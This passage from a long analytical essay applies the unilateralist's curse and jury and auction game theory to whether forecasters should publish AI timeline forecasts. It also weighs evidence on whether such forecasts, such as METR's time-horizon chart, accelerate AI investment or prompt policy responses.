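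The desire for credit for being first is the most obvious bias towards publishing. When a trend is visible in public data, a forecaster who spends a month thinking about the consequences of publishing may lose the credit to someone who thinks about them for only an evening. This pressure grows with the number of people who could publish the finding.

Forecasters' own interests can favor either publishing or withholding a forecast. An independent writer with paying subscribers benefits from a striking chart, and a research institute has to show its donors that people read its work. An evaluator that relies on AI companies for access has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. Evaluators sometimes criticize these companies anyway, as METR did when it publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's risk report while depending on the company for its data.

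Fear of blame is the main bias towards silence with experimental support, but in the experiments by Lewis and colleagues it reduced the curse only when few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high. By contrast, many forecasters work with public data, and if investment in AI rises next year, nobody will be able to trace it to a particular chart. Fear of blame is therefore likely to be weakest when many people could publish, which is also when the curse is strongest.

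The average bias of a group can also be misleading. Suppose that four of the five forecasters underrate publishing by half a standard deviation, and the fifth, who badly wants the credit, overrates it by a full standard deviation. On average, the group is biased against publishing. Yet someone publishes the harmful finding 62% of the time, more often than if nobody were biased, because the fifth forecaster alone publishes it half the time.

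### Withholding as delay

Publication is mostly irreversible. A forecaster can correct a mistaken date, as many have done, but the correction won't reach everyone who saw the original or recover money already invested.

Silence, by contrast, seldom lasts. Suppose that five new people notice a harmful trend (V = −1) every three months, and that each follows their own judgment. The chance that somebody publishes it is 57.8% within three months, 82% within six months and 97% within a year. If every newcomer used the threshold of 1.13, the chance within a year would be only 28%. But a forecaster who holds back today cannot make the people who find the trend later use that threshold.

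If a trend is bound to come out, V should measure the effect of publishing it now instead of later. If a chart would otherwise appear in three months, publishing it today does three months' worth of harm or good, however dramatic its contents. In the example, the writer's post about the two-month doubling time therefore had a smaller effect than it seemed, whether it was harmful or beneficial.

Delaying publication is more useful when someone can use the extra time. The American physicists who withheld their papers in 1940 kept useful measurements from Germany during a war, when even a year mattered. A forecaster who delays publishing a timeline by three months so that a government can prepare may also help, provided that someone has told the government about the forecast. If nobody uses the extra time, the delay only leaves the public with less time to react.

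### A faster doubling time in public data

The example of the five groups, in which METR's doubling time drops to two months, fits the model well. The data are public, so several people can find the trend independently, and none of them needs permission. An unknown writer's chart could spread almost as widely as an institute's because readers can check the calculation themselves, and nobody can withdraw the chart afterwards.

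Some departures from the model offset one another. Suppose that half of the variance in the five groups' errors is shared because they read the same chart and commentary, and that the wish for credit makes all of them overrate publishing by half a standard deviation. The shared errors lower the risk and the bias raises it, leaving a 65% chance that the harmful finding is published, not far from the basic model's 57.8%.

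The writer in this case had good reason to hesitate. The right adjustment depended mostly on how many others had noticed the trend. With an even chance for each of them, the writer should have posted only if their estimate of V was above about 0.7. Holding back would probably have gained a few months at most.

### A finding from inside a company

METR's assessment of Anthropic fits the model badly. Outside the company, only METR had the evidence, and it had agreed to let Anthropic remove any of it, so publishing the sensitive details required approval from both. Even if both were unbiased, they would both approve a harmful disclosure (V = −1) only 2.5% of the time, and Anthropic's commercial interests gave it a reason to block useful disclosures too. Applying the principle of conformity to METR's decision to publish would have made an already overcautious process more cautious.

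METR could infer nothing from other forecasters' silence, because those forecasters had never seen the data. The publisher's identity also mattered far more than it does for a public trend, and an anonymous post with the same headline number would have convinced few people. According to Lorica, METR's staff had spent eleven weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees. Readers couldn't repeat that work, so they had to trust the staff's judgment.

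The model does apply to leaks. Anyone at METR or Anthropic who had seen the internal data could have disclosed it alone, and the more people the two organisations involved, the more likely it was that someone would think a leak justified. Confidentiality agreements reduce that risk, much as laws and customs do in other fields.

This situation ended when METR published the doubled pace. Anyone could then extend it into a forecast, as Cotra did, and many people could again each decide alone whether to publish one.

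## Is private caution enough, or must forecasters talk?

Suppose fifteen people extend METR's estimate for Anthropic and arrive at the same alarming date. None of them knows who the others are, so they can't confer. Each can still be cautious in private by considering that the others may have found the same date and decided not to publish it.

Game theorists have studied the same problem in juries. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, modelled a jury that convicts only if every juror votes to. Any one juror can cause an acquittal, just as any one forecaster can publish a forecast. They found that the unanimity rule can produce many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals, and that larger juries may convict the innocent more often. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* applies their model to the unilateralist's curse.

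### Fifteen people follow their impressions

The jury model is simpler than the one Bostrom and colleagues use. A finding is equally likely to be useful or harmful. Each of the fifteen forecasters has a favourable or unfavourable impression of it, which is right 75% of the time and independent of the others' impressions. Releasing a harmful finding is as bad as withholding a useful one, and all the forecasters want the group to decide correctly.

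If everyone follows their own impression, a harmful finding stays private only when all fifteen recognise the harm. The chance of that is 0.75^15, or 1.3%, so someone publishes the finding 98.7% of the time. Someone almost always publishes a useful finding too. Since half of all findings are harmful, the group is wrong about 49% of the time, compared with 50% if it published everything unread.

A rational forecaster wouldn't go along with this. Anyone with a favourable impression can reason that their choice matters only in the decisive case, when the other fourteen all stay silent. If those fourteen are following their impressions, all of them must have unfavourable ones. The forecaster's own impression gives odds of 3 to 1 that the finding is useful, but each of the others gives 3 to 1 that it is harmful. With n forecasters whose impressions are right with probability p, the chance that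 the finding is useful is then

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n − 2)).

For fifteen forecasters, that is about one in 1.6 million. The forecaster should keep quiet despite the favourable impression, and so should anyone else who reasons the same way. Everyone following their own impression is therefore not an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy.

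Permanent silence isn't an equilibrium either. If the other fourteen would never publish, their silence carries no information about this finding. A forecaster with a favourable impression then puts the chance that the finding is useful back at 75%, and should publish it. But the other fourteen can reason the same way, and if they all start publishing on a favourable impression, their silence becomes a warning again.

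### Publishing one time in seven

The way out is for each forecaster to publish only some of the findings they view favourably. Let g be the probability that someone with a favourable impression publishes. People with unfavourable impressions never do. Any given forecaster then stays silent with probability 1 − 0.75g if the finding is useful, and 1 − 0.25g if it is harmful. The group is in equilibrium when the silence of the other fourteen exactly cancels one favourable impression:

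3 × ((1 − 0.75g) / (1 − 0.25g))^14 = 1.

The solution is g = 0.145, or about one time in seven. At that rate, each person's silence is only 8% more likely for a harmful finding than for a useful one, but fourteen silences together are three times as likely. In the decisive case, a forecaster with a favourable impression then sees even odds that the finding is useful or harmful, and has no reason to prefer publishing or staying silent.

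Leaving the decision to chance can help fifteen people who can't communicate, because it reduces the number who act. If all fifteen used the rule on a useful finding, between one and two of them would publish on average. For a harmful finding, the average would be about 0.5. Someone who decides alone never gains from choosing at random, because they should simply publish if the odds favour it.

This private caution lowers the group's error rate from 49% to 30%, but other arrangements do better:

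| Rule for fifteen forecasters | Harmful finding comes out | Useful finding stays private | Group is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own impression | 98.7% | almost never | 49% |
| Each publishes a favourable finding one time in seven | 43% | 18% | 30% |
| One named person decides | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Fifteen rational, well-meaning and suitably cautious people therefore do worse than any one of them would alone. They have fifteen times as much evidence, but no way of combining it. Choosing a different probability wouldn't help, because one time in seven already minimises the group's errors.

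Adding cautious forecasters slightly raises the group's error rate, from 27% with three to 29% with five, and the rate levels off near 31% as more join. Bostrom and colleagues are right that sufficiently rational people can manage the curse without communicating, but in this model they still make many mistakes.

The forecasters also need to know roughly how many of them there are. If they set their caution for a group of fifteen when there are only five, they withhold a useful finding 56% of the time. If they set it for five when there are fifteen, at least one of them publishes a harmful finding 82% of the time. An independent writer with public data could easily misjudge the number by that much in either direction.

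The right amount of caution also depends on the stakes. If releasing a harmful finding is twice as bad as withholding a useful one, each forecaster should publish only about 6% of the findings they view favourably. Harmful findings then come out 19% of the time, but more than half of the useful ones stay private. A small group with the opposite priorities can follow their impressions. Suppose three forecasters are each right 60% of the time and think withholding a useful finding is nine times as bad as releasing a harmful one. If one of them has a favourable impression, the chance that the finding is useful is 40% even when the other two have unfavourable impressions, and a 10% chance is enough to justify publishing.

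Letting one named person decide is also an equilibrium. If the others always stay silent, the named person's choice settles the outcome, so they should follow their own impression. Anyone else with a favourable impression has to weigh it against the named person's silence, and the two pieces of evidence cancel, so they have no reason to publish. But it is hard to choose that person when the fifteen have never met. A field could agree in advance that whoever collected the data decides, which would let METR decide whether to publish forecasts built on its time horizons. Outsiders who think METR is too slow or too quick to publish would have little reason to accept that rule.

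### Knowing when an impression is strong

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, by contrast, private caution does better than a single decider. The results differ because the jury model allows only two impressions, favourable and unfavourable, so a forecaster who has noticed something decisive is in the same position as one with a vague hunch, and both have to leave the decision to chance.

Suppose instead that impressions vary in strength, spread evenly from barely more than 50% likely to be right to almost certain, and that forecasters know how strong theirs are. The average is still 75%, so a lone forecaster is still wrong 25% of the time. But if fifteen forecasters don't talk and each publishes only when at least 92% sure that the finding is useful, the group is now wrong about 9% of the time instead of 30%.

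Whether private caution is enough therefore depends largely on whether forecasters can tell their good judgments from their bad ones. If their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy, publishing only when confident is no better than deciding at random whether to publish, and the error rate returns to 30%.

AI forecasters get little practice at judging whether to publish. They can eventually check a predicted date against events, but nobody tells them whether publishing it did more good than harm. Some will still have grounds for confidence, such as a conversation with an official who needs the forecast in order to act, but general enthusiasm about informing the public is a poor reason to claim 92% confidence.

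### What a vote adds

The majority-vote figure comes from adding up the chances that eight or more of the fifteen are wrong:

Σ C(15, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(15 − k), for k from 8 to 15.

C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people make the mistake. The total is 1.7%. Small groups benefit too. A majority vote of three people is wrong 15.6% of the time, a vote of five 10.4%, and a vote of nine 4.9%. If the writer with the alarming date voted with two of the other fourteen, and the remaining twelve left the decision to those three, the error rate would be about half that of fifteen cautious people who don't confer.

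That depends on the other twelve staying out of it. Suppose the fifteen split into five separate groups of three, and each group publishes if two of its members are in favour. A harmful finding then gets published 57% of the time, because any one group can release it. This is well below 98.7%, but the curse now operates between groups instead of individuals. Each group would need to add some caution of its own or talk to the others, and much the same is true of forecasters who consult only their friends.

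Shared mistakes make voting much less of an advantage. Suppose an influential essay on whether to publish such forecasts has a 75% chance of being right, and each forecaster has a 20% chance of adopting its conclusion. The vote is then wrong about 6% of the time. If each forecaster's chance of adopting it is 50%, the vote is wrong 21% of the time, barely better than the 25% for one person deciding alone. In that case, when the essay is wrong, about half the group adopts its mistake, and a few independent errors among the rest are enough to make the majority wrong.

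Forecasters would therefore do better to poll fewer people with different sources than to add a tenth person who has read the essay.

### How cautious people really are

In experiments where one person's choice can decide the outcome, people do better than the naive model predicts but worse than the rational model predicts.

Lewis and colleagues ran the most direct test, a set of eight experiments which found that people usually act alone too often. Baldava's *Unilateralist* simulates one of their games on a computer. One of two boxes contains a reward, and the group opens box A unless any one player decides to impose box B. Each player gets a private signal pointing to one of the boxes and is told how reliable that signal is, from 51% to 100%. Players decide in advance how reliable a signal for box B must be before they will act on it.

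This closely resembles the case of the fifteen forecasters with impressions of varying strength. In a group of three, players should act only on signals that are at least about 75% reliable. Using data from the original experiment, Baldava estimates that the players' actual average threshold is 75.8% when the reward is one cent, so a typical player in a small group is about right. But the best threshold rises to about 92% for a group of fifteen and 97% for fifty, while the players' average, by the same estimate, rises by only one percentage point for every forty people added. Raising the reward to a dollar adds 4.4 points to the players' average.

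Individual thresholds also vary a lot, and the least cautious player has the most influence. Fifteen players with thresholds like these would open the wrong box about 34% of the time for a cent and 29% of the time for a dollar. One player deciding for everyone would be wrong about 25% of the time, and fifteen players using the best threshold would be wrong about 9% of the time.

Jury experiments show a similar pattern. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey put people in groups of three or six and showed each person a ball from one of two jars. The ball's colour indicated the correct jar 70% of the time. The group then voted on which jar it was, and in some sessions the verdict equivalent to conviction required everyone's agreement. A juror whose ball pointed to innocence could therefore acquit alone, just as a forecaster with a favourable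 impression can publish alone.

In theory, jurors whose own evidence points to innocence should still vote to convict 31% of the time in a group of three and 65% of the time in a group of six. In the experiment, they did so a little more than a third of the time in groups of three and a little less than half the time in groups of six. Voting against their own evidence because of what other people's votes would imply is surprisingly sophisticated, but jurors in the larger groups didn't do it often enough. If half the jurors in that position vote to convict, a jury of six acquits a guilty defendant 62% of the time, compared with 49% at the theoretical rate. Such an acquittal is equivalent to somebody releasing a harmful finding.

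*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites this experiment as evidence that individuals take account of the case in which their own choice is decisive, but adds that the theory predicts group decisions less well. Juries that had to be unanimous convicted fewer innocent defendants than majority-rule juries did, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted.

Auctions test the same reasoning with money. In a classroom experiment reported in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983), business students bid on jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. Their average estimate was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. The most optimistic bidders therefore overpaid on average, even though the group was too pessimistic.

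In *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions* (1986), Kagel and Levin found that experienced bidders made a profit in groups of three or four but lost money in groups of six or seven. These bidders had learned to be cautious, but not how much more cautious to be in a larger group.

Companies seem to do better. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003) studied firms that bid for the right to drill for oil and gas in American coastal waters, and found that their bids allowed sensibly for the winner's curse. But an oil company employs specialists to prepare its bids and eventually finds out how much oil was there, whereas a forecaster who publishes too readily never sees a comparable loss. Skill at one kind of problem also may not carry over to another. When the same people play a jury game and an auction game in the laboratory, their play in one is a poor predictor of their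 play in the other.

These experiments suggest that private caution works tolerably well among three or four people but is least reliable when many people could act. Telling forecasters to "be careful" won't fix that if they already think they are. A forecaster could instead estimate how many others have the finding and use that number to set a threshold for publishing, before considering how promising the finding looks.

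### When people can talk first

Talking improves decisions even if everybody can still act alone. Suppose the fifteen forecasters tell each other their impressions honestly. Opposite impressions cancel, so only the difference between the number of favourable and unfavourable ones matters. If eight are favourable and seven unfavourable, the finding has a 75% chance of being useful. If seven are favourable, the chance is 25%, and if six are, it is 4%. An enthusiast who hears that nine of the other fourteen disagree can still publish, but no longer has a good reason to.

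Laboratory groups behave much like this. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), Goeree and Yariv had groups of nine make jury-style decisions by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. When participants couldn't communicate, the voting rule strongly affected the outcome, as theory predicts. When they could chat first, most of them shared what they had seen. The groups then made better decisions under every rule, and the choice of rule mattered much less. This suggests that letting any forecaster publish alone is less dangerous after an honest discussion than the basic model implies.

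*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial to the jury model. If a mistrial is possible, a lone dissenter can prevent a verdict but can't acquit the defendant. Forecasters have no equivalent of a mistrial, because a lone dissenter can always publish.

The participants in these experiments were strangers reporting a ball or a signal, and had little to lose by telling the truth. Forecasters may have different priorities. One who thinks withholding a useful finding is nine times as bad as releasing a harmful one would publish whenever the chance that the finding is useful exceeds 10%. After an honest poll of the fifteen, this person would disagree with a majority vote only if exactly seven impressions were favourable, which happens less than 3% of the time. But the same person has a reason to report an unfavourable impression as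 favourable, to try to tip a close vote. If several people do this, the poll no longer measures the group's real impressions.

Decision rules also affect whether people bother to talk. Feddersen later studied how voting rules affect the incentive to discuss, and told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity seemed to encourage discussion less than some people had thought. Forecasters who can publish alone have a similar problem, because they don't have to persuade anyone. The forecaster who most wants to publish has the least to gain from asking others, and also has the impression that most needs checking.

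## Does publishing AI forecasts speed up AI?

The unilateralist's curse does harm only when V, the value of publishing, is negative. Most people who think V is negative worry that publishing forecasts speeds up AI, so the case for caution depends heavily on whether it does.

Publishing AI forecasts could speed up AI by attracting investment, making companies or countries race harder, or showing researchers which approach is working. The value of publishing also depends on how governments and safety researchers respond.

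A rough calculation gives a sense of scale for investment. Suppose that spending on AI doubles every year, and that AI reaches some ability when spending reaches a certain level. A forecast that permanently raises spending by a fraction r then brings the date forward by

log₂(1 + r) years.

Raising spending by 1% brings AI forward by about five days, and raising it by 10% brings it forward by about 50. A forecast would have to double spending to bring AI forward by a year. But small effects add up, and ten charts that each raised spending by 1% would together speed it up by more than seven weeks.

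### A race between two states

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled rivalry between two states that are building a dangerous technology, such as a powerful AI system. Each state starts with a research capability x, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ. It then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s. The first state wins with probability

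e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)).

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. At m = 0, each side wins half the time, regardless of any lead. A side with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time at m = 6 and 88% of the time at m = 20.

The winner then uses the technology, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − η, where η measures "enmity", or how much a state minds losing. The first state therefore tries to maximise

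s₁ × P(first wins) + (1 − η) × s₂ × P(second wins).

Cutting safety makes a state likelier to win but makes its victory worth less.

When both states know each other's capability, their choices depend on the gap between them. In the extreme case where any lead guarantees a win, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.9, a leader with a lead of 0.9 or more takes no risks. With a lead of 0.45, the chance of disaster is 50%, and with a lead of 0.09 it is 90%.

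When each state knows only its own capability, weak states are the dangerous ones. A state that knew it was far behind would have little reason to take risks, but one that only suspects this may take them to catch up. Secrecy therefore prevents the risk-taking that comes from knowing a race is close, but also the caution that comes from knowing it is lopsided. In the paper's main example (μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9), public knowledge is safer than secrecy when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. If small leads don't decide the race, even close rivals stay fairly careful, because cutting corners gains them too little.

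Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. When the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival. The United States had given its own satellite programme low priority, but it launched a satellite four months after Sputnik. These cases don't test the model, since the two programmes differed in many other ways.

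The model also fixes each state's budget, so no state can respond to news by spending more, and that omission matters a great deal here. The model describes how careful the racers are but not how soon they finish. In a summary of an earlier draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including their own.

### What a forecast tells a competitor

A company that knows AI will probably match the best human researchers in 2027 knows that the race is near its end, but not who is ahead. The model's comparison of public and private knowledge therefore doesn't apply directly to most forecasts.

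A forecast could still change how the racers behave. States that expect fast, predictable progress probably also expect extra effort to bring results; that is, they believe m is high. If the technology looks powerful enough to settle who dominates the world, losing looks worse, so η rises too. In the model, both changes generally make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can raise the risk needlessly. A well-founded forecast would have the same effect on safety choices, because they depend on what the racers believe.

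The atomic bomb offers some evidence that forecasts can speed up a technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the Americans could predict fairly accurately how long the work would take. Most of the Manhattan Project's funding came after that, reaching 0.4% of national income in 1944. But the country was already at war by 1942, and officials were acting on secret forecasts from their own experts, so the case provides little evidence about the effects of publishing forecasts.

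Some AI publications do reveal a rival's position. Every other company could learn from METR's assessment of Anthropic that Anthropic's research had roughly doubled in pace. The model implies that a competitor that concludes it can't catch up should become more careful, and one that thinks it is only just behind should become less careful. METR's ordinary time-horizon chart reveals much less, because it mostly covers released models, which competitors can test for themselves.

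### Investors and the METR chart

In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) argued that people worried about AI should spend less time on dates and more on campaigning for a pause. In the discussion that followed, the blogger titotal described the worry that investors who are convinced that powerful AI is near, but not that it is dangerous, will "rush to invest briefcases full of cash into the AI race."

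Ben West of METR replied that he had worried about this before publishing a paper, but that the fear hadn't really come true. The paper was almost certainly *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time-horizon chart. West hadn't noticed any jump in the share price of Nvidia, the main AI chipmaker. The venture capitalists he heard from wanted to back small start-ups that build products on existing models, since few venture firms have enough money to invest in the big AI companies. He also found that people who took short timelines seriously nearly always came to care about the risks.

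This is useful testimony from someone who was looking for the harm, but it is weak evidence. West glanced at a share price and did not run a statistical test. He also pointed out that his contacts were a biased sample, because the largest investors probably think they have better information than METR's and have no reason to call. And start-ups that build on existing models pay the big AI companies for access, so some of the money invested in them helps fund larger models.

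Nvidia's share price is a poor gauge of acceleration in any case. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a news report that Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in value when the Chinese company DeepSeek raised doubts about how much AI developers needed to spend. AI news can therefore move the price, which makes the lack of a visible jump after METR's paper slightly reassuring. But the price fell on news that good AI might be cheaper to build, so a forecast could speed up AI and lower Nvidia's price at the same time.

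West was also writing less than a month after the paper came out. A year later the chart had a much bigger audience. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, says Wall Street investors are obsessed with the chart and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's scores. It links the chart to hundreds of billions of dollars spent on data centres and chips, and suggests that it is only a slight exaggeration to say the chart is holding up the global stock market, but it names no investor or executive who changed a decision because of the chart. Companies that were building data centres anyway would also have liked a chart that seemed to justify the spending.

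Sequoia Capital's *2026* is more direct evidence, because it shows a leading venture capital firm using the trend to advise others. "If there's one exponential curve to bet on," Sequoia wrote, it is the performance of agents on long tasks. Sequoia extended METR's trend to tasks that take an expert a full day by 2028 and a full year by 2034, and urged founders to build products around it. This fits West's account, since the advice was aimed at start-ups. Sequoia also used the old doubling time of seven months. If that was enough to make investors enthusiastic, cutting the doubling time from 3.6 months to two might not make them much more so.

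Investors may also be reading too much into the chart. In January 2026, one of its main authors complained on METR's website that many people overstated its precision and drew conclusions the evidence didn't fully support. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar complaint. Its author suspects that the chart has influenced major investment decisions, but has "not been in any boardrooms." No one else who has written publicly about the question seems to have firsthand knowledge of those decisions either.

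### A fictional crisis and a real sell-off

The clearest market reaction to writing about AI's future came in February 2026. On a Sunday, Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, posted an imagined account of 2028 in which AI agents have replaced huge numbers of office workers and consumer spending has collapsed. The Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points the next day, and TheStreet named the post as the main reason, even though Citrini had stated that the post wasn't a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) was more cautious, suggesting that the fall may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction."

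Citrini's post was only part of the cause. Bad news about tariffs came out the same day, according to another article in TheStreet. Investors were also already nervous before the post, and had spent weeks selling shares in companies that AI might hurt. On 12 February the S&P 500 index dropped 1.6%, and the software company AppLovin lost almost a fifth of its value despite reporting better profits than analysts expected, according to Fortune (2026).

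Still, Citrini, an obscure firm with a striking story, apparently helped to move the whole market. It is unclear whether this accelerated AI. Investors sold shares in software, payment and delivery companies, which they expected AI to hurt. Some of that money may have gone to AI developers, but none of these reports shows that it did. Falling share prices could equally have made politicians more willing to slow AI development.

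### Would rivals race anyway?

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project used to think that openness about advanced AI would set off a dangerous race, with rivals speeding up when AGI milestones were announced. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the best humans at every mental task.) In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he wrote that he now expected rivals to be "racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless." He also expected the Chinese government to find out what American companies were doing whether or not the public knew. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

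If Kokotajlo is right, secrecy mostly keeps information from the people who might slow the race down. Statements by industry insiders fit his description. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race on their own, and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain everyone. These insiders don't need to read a forecast to know that the stakes are high.

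But the argument has gaps. Companies racing "as hard as they can" are still limited by money, and one can go faster if a forecast persuades investors to buy it twice as many chips. The point about foreign spying also doesn't apply between American companies, which probably know less about each other than a determined intelligence service does. If one of them publishes details of its progress, the others may learn which line of research to follow. Kokotajlo was writing about what companies should disclose, and he said he wasn't confident in his conclusions.

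His argument works better for outside forecasts than for the disclosures he had in mind. A rival company would learn little from a doubling time calculated from public data. It could still surprise officials, and investors who don't follow AI closely.

### Epoch's trend research

Critics have accused Epoch AI of helping the wrong readers. One complained that it tells investors and policymakers that AI is enormously valuable, shows developers which bottlenecks to get around, and gives them benchmarks to aim for. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, replied in a personal capacity that better evidence would improve decisions elsewhere. He conceded that some of Epoch's work, such as its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and a paper on training models across several sites, had plausibly sped up AI, and said that Epoch accepted this as a trade-off of its mission. Although nervous about it, he favoured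 slightly faster AI development.

The complaint covers benchmarks, bottleneck studies and trend lines, which probably have very different effects. A benchmark gives engineers a score to improve, and a bottleneck study can show them where to focus. A trend line does neither, so it can speed up AI only by changing how much people want to invest or compete. Sevilla's concession was about a benchmark and a technical paper, not forecasts.

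Some of Epoch's staff left to start Mechanize, which aims to speed up automation. But they had done the research themselves, so they would have known its conclusions even if Epoch had never published them.

### Do governments and safety researchers respond?

The benefits of publishing are about as poorly documented as the harms. tlevin, a commenter on Elmore's post, said that data-backed forecasts had already drawn the attention of new people, including some in governments, to the risks of AI. Elmore answered that timelines tend to cause panic and lead people to argue about the date instead of the danger.

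*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, observes that decision-makers have historically made little use of forecasts, partly because a forecast seldom shows how their choices would change the outcome. A minister who is told that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know which policy would lower that chance. The review recommends conditional forecasts, such as how the expected date would shift under different levels of investment or diplomatic agreements. This matters for the sign of V because an investor can act on a date alone by buying shares, while a legislator needs to know what to do about it. Adding conditional forecasts makes a useful policy response more likely without giving investors much more reason to buy.

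In response to METR's assessment of Anthropic, a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report. Most forecasts get less political response than that, though requesting evidence is a much smaller step than passing a law.

Safety researchers clearly read forecasts. *How to game the METR plot* argues that they change their timelines and research priorities too much because of one chart. Elmore had seen people abandon promising projects that would have produced results around 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which turned out to be worse. If this is common, even an accurate forecast can reduce the amount of useful safety work.

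Others in the same discussion thought that only large differences in timelines should affect anyone's plans. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought it was useful to know whether powerful AI is two, five or twenty years away, but that finer distinctions often weren't useful. The same reasoning applies to the harm. An investor who already expects powerful AI within a few years has little reason to spend more if a forecaster moves the date from 2028 to 2027. Most new forecasts probably have a small V, whether positive or negative, except those that first convince an important group of readers that powerful AI is close.

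### How to measure the effect

An event study would be better than watching Nvidia's share price. Researchers estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then subtract that expected movement from the actual return on the day of publication. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) sets out a design of this kind for announcements that change what investors believe AI agents can do. One difficulty is that events can overlap. In the paper's calendar, news coverage on 23 February 2026, the Monday of the Citrini sell-off, came so close to another event on the 24th that counting both would have measured the same shock twice.

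Ordinary noise is a bigger problem. If a share's unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 3%, a 1% reaction to one chart is invisible. The number of similar publications needed to bring an effect of size d to two standard errors is

(2 × 3% / d)²,

which is 36 for an effect of 1%. Each would also have to surprise investors, because prices already reflect whatever they expected. And even a clear result can be hard to interpret. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* reports a finding by the economists Andrews and Farboodi that long-term bond yields fell around AI model releases, along with the opposite pattern for models whose weights anyone can download. Investors who expected AI to bring much faster growth should, on the usual theory, have pushed yields up.

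If METR posted each new time horizon after a random delay of between one and fifteen days, researchers could more easily separate the market's reaction to the time horizon from its reaction to the model's release. Readers would lose very little by waiting.

Surveys could reach the private investors whose decisions don't show up in share prices. A survey could show a chart to a randomly chosen half of them and ask everyone to divide a sum between AI developers, chip makers, start-ups and unrelated companies. This would be more reliable than asking investors whether the chart influenced them, since people are bad at knowing what changed their minds. It would also test West's impression that the money goes to start-ups, without relying on whoever happens to contact METR.

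Internal documents would be the most informative evidence. A budget request that cited METR's trend would show that the chart had reached the people who buy the chips, and a decision to shorten safety testing because a forecast had moved would be direct evidence of harm. Researchers would also need drafts from before publication, because an executive who has already decided to spend the money will cite any chart that supports the decision. They would need to examine government documents in the same way, since looking only at investors and companies would miss whatever good the forecast did.
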